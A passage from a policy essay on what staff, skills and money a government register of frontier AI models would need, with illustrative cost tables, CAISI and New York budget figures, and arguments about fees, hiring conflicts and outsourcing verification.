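Checking and enforcement are harder for open-weight models. If Alder registers an open-weight Kestrel, a hospital that downloads an exact copy can confirm what it has by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one in the register. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so a modified Kestrel that a stranger has uploaded under another name won't match, and the hospital has to trust the stranger's account of where it came from. If Alder never registers the model, there may be no seller who loses revenue as a result.

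The rule still has some force against open-weight models, because most businesses run large models through cloud companies rather than on their own computers, and those companies are few and easy to find. A registrar could put the duty on them and on websites that distribute models, rather than on the hospital. Someone determined to misuse Kestrel could avoid both, but a register can't do much to stop that person anyway.

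The rule puts pressure on foreign developers, which fines often can't do. Larch, the imaginary company in Shanghai, may have no American office or assets, so it could ignore a penalty from a US registrar, but losing every American business customer would be harder to ignore. If Larch refuses to file, though, those customers lose a model they may depend on. The rule then works much like an import ban, except that Larch can end it by completing a form.

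Larch's form would also be the hardest to verify. An American registrar couldn't inspect Larch's data centre or compel a Chinese cloud provider to produce bills, and an employee in Shanghai who contacted a foreign government could be in serious danger. The registrar could still buy access to the model and test what it does. But it would mostly have to take the company's word on compute and training data, and it should tell officials so in the entry.

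## What staff, skills and money a registrar needs

Before an official can mark Larch's entry as unverified, they have to work out which of its claims nobody has checked. Doing this for a frontier model takes several kinds of knowledge, and few people have more than one. To see whom a registrar has to hire, suppose Alder has just filed an entry for Kestrel in a register that records compute, test results and security measures as well as names.

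### The jobs behind one filing

An intake officer confirms that Alder exists, calls the emergency contact to check that someone answers, and follows up on missing pages. The job needs patience but no knowledge of AI. A lawyer checks whether Alder has listed every owner it should, drafts demands for records, and argues the registrar's case if Alder disputes a penalty. Lawyers also write the rules and handle requests for confidential entries, so even a small office will probably need two.

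A machine-learning engineer checks the compute figure. The 1.3 × 10^26 operations Alder reports for Kestrel may be consistent with the model's parameter and token counts but still leave out a month of reinforcement learning. Someone who has trained large models might notice that Kestrel is better at programming than the training Alder describes would explain, and ask Alder about it.

The engineer, or a colleague who specialises in evaluations, also judges whether Alder's tests showed the full extent of what the model can do. This is slow work. In *What Will It Cost for the US to Be Ready …* (2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains that evaluators have to read closely through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

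The registrar needs specialists for questions that engineers can't answer. If Kestrel scores 44% on a virology test, a virologist has to judge whether the test covers the steps that usually defeat amateurs. If Alder reports that Kestrel broke into a simulated company network, someone who attacks networks for a living has to judge how closely the simulation resembles a real one. Protecting the registrar's own database is different work, mostly checking access logs and updating software, so it needs separate security staff. When Alder and Birch count synthetic data differently, a standards specialist takes the problem to NIST or an international committee to get a definition.

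A registrar's staffing can be compared with the 34 new posts that NIST requests for CAISI, its testing centre, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. They include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers, two specialists in offensive hacking and one standards architect. Three of the 34 are support staff. The list has no lawyers, and no job title mentions biology.

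That suits a centre that tests models but does not penalise anyone. A registrar would also need lawyers and intake officers, but it could borrow some of the biologists. The Institute for Progress expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help CAISI develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. NIST has its own biologists, though the same budget request would cut its biotechnology programme from about $58 million to $38 million.

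### How the mandate sets the size

The number of staff the registrar needs depends mostly on what the law requires it to do with each filing. In an invented example, ten developers file 60 models a year and submit quarterly summaries of internal risk. Staff do a desk review of every filing and examine one in four closely, reading training logs and repeating some of the developer's tests. Each employee has about 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings.

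| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review of a filing | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| Deep check of one model in four | 15 | 400 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Quarterly risk summary | 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.5 |
| **Total for this register** | | | **9,200** | **about 6** |
| Instead: testing every model before release | 60 | 1,500 | 90,000 | 60 |

For the same developers and models, a register with spot checks needs about six people, and an office that must test every model before release needs ten times as many.

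Staffing also depends heavily on the share of models that get a deep check. If the registrar examines half the models, it needs 15,200 hours of work, or ten people. If it examines all 60, it needs eighteen people. A legislature that writes "the registrar shall verify each filing" into a bill therefore triples the staff required, and may not realize it.

A staff of six is also too low in practice, because it was calculated as if any employee could do any of the work. The filings may need only a few hundred hours of virology a year, about a fifth of a full-time job, but the lawyer can't do that work when legal work is slow. A small office has to borrow specialists from other agencies, pay some by the day, or employ more people than the hours seem to justify.

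Developers also tend to release models around the same time. If five of the fifteen deep checks begin in the same month, they require 2,000 hours, while six people have about 750 hours a month between them. The last check would finish nearly three months later even if they did no other work. That delay is tolerable for a register that doesn't hold up releases, but if Alder had to wait for the result before releasing Kestrel, it would complain to a senator.

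The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover institutional costs. It assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts, then adds 10% for other overheads, 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. With one support post for every six technical posts, the six-person register costs about $3.2 million a year and the testing office about $32 million.

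The estimate of 1,500 hours for each model may well be too low. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 if it gets its full $27 million, and four if it gets no increase. With full funding, that is more than $3 million for each report, against about $500,000 for each model in the illustration. The comparison overstates the cost of a report, because CAISI's budget also covers plenty of other work, including research and unpublished tests. Still, 1,500 hours looks optimistic for a model that needs new tests as well as old ones.

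### What governments spend now

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. The often-quoted figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years from a federal technology fund. The centre has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's annual $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's funding as a share of total government spending, because Britain's government is much smaller.

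Nearly everyone who has costed CAISI's work wants it to have more money or staff. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a paper for the centre-left group Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, asks for $50 million to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger successor with 80 to 150 technical staff.

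| Body or proposal | Money a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | 20–30 |
| NIST's request for CAISI in 2027 | $27 million | 34 more posts |
| Institute for Progress, limited centre | $26 million | – |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | $84 million | – |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical |
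| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical (2025) |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 125 (2025) |

The EU figure covers much more than supervising frontier models, because the office's lawyers, economists and technologists also promote AI research and help apply the rest of the AI Act.

None of these figures is the cost of a register. The Institute for Progress's $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following the field, and $10.2 million for work with industry and foreign governments. A registrar could leave most of that work to CAISI. But none of the four main categories in the $84 million covers processing filings or taking a developer to court.

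The most expensive item in the Federation of American Scientists' plan is a secure facility for holding companies' model weights. Some tests require a copy of the weights, and anyone who holds a frontier model's weights has to defend them against foreign intelligence services. The computers could be modest, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the Federation wants them in a facility with no outside connections and better security than existing data centres have. Without such a facility, it argues, the government can't hold the weights safely. A registrar avoids this cost if it reads Alder's logs at Alder's offices and tests Kestrel through an ordinary account.

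Congress has not yet settled on a budget for CAISI. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the $20 million in a separate vote.

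NIST's managers could move money to CAISI from elsewhere, as the Institute for Progress suggests, but they may have less to move. The House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

### Duties without money

Obernolte's other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal registrar but give it almost no resources. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that one line in the definitions section establishes the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring power. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

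The Under Secretary would nevertheless have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model or framework counts as new. The office would also have to receive incident reports, examine applications from verifiers and open the register. A new agency can spend 180 days just finding a building and getting security clearances for its staff. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could fix this by appropriating money, but the bill as introduced doesn't require it to.

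### New York's small office

New York's first full-time hire for DIGIT was a lawyer, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Governor Hochul announced the hire on 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the office's filing portal opened. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, as Spangler reported.

This is a sensible first appointment for the register that New York actually has. If fifteen developers each file a statement of names and owners every two years, and each statement takes ten hours to process, the register needs 75 hours of work a year, or about two weeks. The quarterly risk summaries need more time and expertise. Sixty summaries a year at 20 hours each would take 1,200 hours, most of a full-time post, and the person reading them needs to know how frontier models work.

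DIGIT can turn to the state's new research centre at Binghamton for technical help. University researchers can test models that are on sale, and they aren't bound by civil service pay grades. But the RAISE Act restricts the risk summaries to authorised staff, so DIGIT will have to decide whether the researchers can read them. It should also ask whether any of them take grants from the companies. The attorney general's AI enforcement unit began recruiting in November and may be seeking some of the same candidates as DIGIT.

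### Who pays, and what they can ask for

A legislature can fund a registrar from general taxation or by charging developers. New York charges each large frontier developer a share of DIGIT's costs.

The companies can afford to fund the registrar. If ten developers split the bill equally, the six-person office in the illustration would cost each of them about $320,000 a year, and the testing office $3.2 million. The larger sum is 0.6% of revenue for a company that has just passed New York's $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the biggest. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the smaller companies, but a company that earned half the group's revenue would then pay half the registrar's costs.

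A company has less influence over a registrar funded by compulsory fees than over an auditor it hires. Alder can't switch to another registrar or withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. But it can lobby the legislature for a smaller registrar budget, or for something in return for the fee. American drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and every few years the agency negotiates targets for review speed with the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model. Congress sets its budget, and the commission then recovers nearly all of it from the companies it regulates, so they pay for the commission without deciding how large it is.

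The FRONTIER Act allows a fee only to offset the cost of handling disclosure statements, the cheapest part of the Under Secretary's work. Appropriations would cover the rest.

Tax money frees a registrar from relying on the companies but makes it dependent on politicians, and CAISI shows how strong that dependence can be. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre, now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reports.

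Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October news report that three senior officials from the centre would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Fees would not have prevented any of this, because the White House's influence comes from its power to appoint, dismiss and reassign people. Even a well-funded office can lose its director. A registrar that has to publish embarrassing facts needs protection for its head at least as much as it needs secure funding. For example, the law could fix the director's term and require the office to publish its reports by set dates. Neither measure guarantees protection, since presidents have dismissed officials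 with fixed terms before.

### Hiring people the companies also want

NIST's request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each of the new scientists and engineers. Even the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute, so a good evaluation scientist could triple their income by leaving. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200. Bonuses can raise the total to $250,600, and a special designation for critical posts can raise it further, but managers need approval from the government's personnel office.

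No government will match what frontier AI companies pay, but it may not have to. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. Expressing interest takes little effort, and most of those people have presumably never trained a frontier model. But CAISI has recruited from frontier companies on government salaries, so some people will accept lower pay for a while.

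Short stays suit some jobs better than others. An engineer can design a good test in a year, and the registrar can keep using it after the engineer leaves. An analyst who reads Alder's risk summaries is much more useful after eight of them than after two, because the changes from one summary to the next are often the interesting part. A registrar might therefore hire testers on short terms and offer better pay and promotion to keep its analysts.

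Recruits' shares in AI companies are a harder problem than their salaries. Federal ethics rules generally stop officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a recruit from an AI company may have to sell most of their investments in the industry, which may be hard if the company is private. The recruit could instead keep the shares and stay away from that company's filings, but this is workable in a department of thousands, not in an office of six with two engineers. An engineer who owns part of one AI company also has an interest in what happens to its closest rival, and could end up excused from most of the work.

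Secondments make the same difficulty worse. An existing federal scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profit bodies and government-funded research centres, and share the cost with the lender. The America First Policy Institute suggests going further, by extending a Pentagon exchange programme across the government to bring in AI specialists from companies, and by creating a reserve of technologists who serve up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs.

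Borrowing staff from companies is a reasonable way for an agency that is installing software to get skilled people, but it could be disastrous for a registrar. A reservist who reads Birch's confidential training figures on Monday and returns to work at Alder on Thursday could save Alder months just by knowing which method worked, without stealing anything. Company secondees could still help to write instructions for counting compute, or teach the registrar's staff how training runs go wrong, but they shouldn't open the filings. Permanent staff who do open them should have to wait before joining a company whose secrets they have read.

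### Keeping the work in-house

A registrar could address these hiring problems by outsourcing the work. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues accepted that outside bodies can be quicker and cheaper, because they already have the experts and can spread their costs over many clients. They still recommended against outsourcing, citing two examples.

The US government has relied on judgments from companies with a financial reason to be lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs. Boeing certified parts of the 737 MAX this way, and after two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found serious shortcomings in the certification. The government also relied on credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and they had a similar conflict of interest.

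McKernon and colleagues also argue that an office which outsources its first tasks never learns to do them. They want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write AI policy. This part of their case is stronger than the part about conflicts of interest, because careful contracts can reduce those conflicts but can't give officials the experience that a contractor's staff gained instead.

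Sexton compares government testing with testing by the private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license, and gives the best reasons for preferring the verifiers. Developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the FDA can take years to make a decision. Private bodies may also be harder for a president to pressure, an argument that the past year at CAISI has made more persuasive than it was in 2024. But Sexton concedes that verifiers paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps, and that getting classified information would be more cumbersome for them than for a government agency.

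These arguments apply to different parts of the work. Speed matters most for tests that delay a release, and a register doesn't require such tests. Keeping the list, deciding whether a filing is complete and choosing which developers to investigate require few people but considerable public authority, so outsourcing them would gain little. Outside help is most useful for testing, because testing needs specialists whom a small office can't keep busy all year.

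Also, in the Boeing and credit-rating cases, the company under examination employed or paid the examiner. A registrar can avoid this by collecting the money from Alder as part of its fee, choosing the laboratory itself, and owning the results. It would still need at least one employee who could repeat the laboratory's test, since otherwise nobody in the office could tell a careful report from a careless one.
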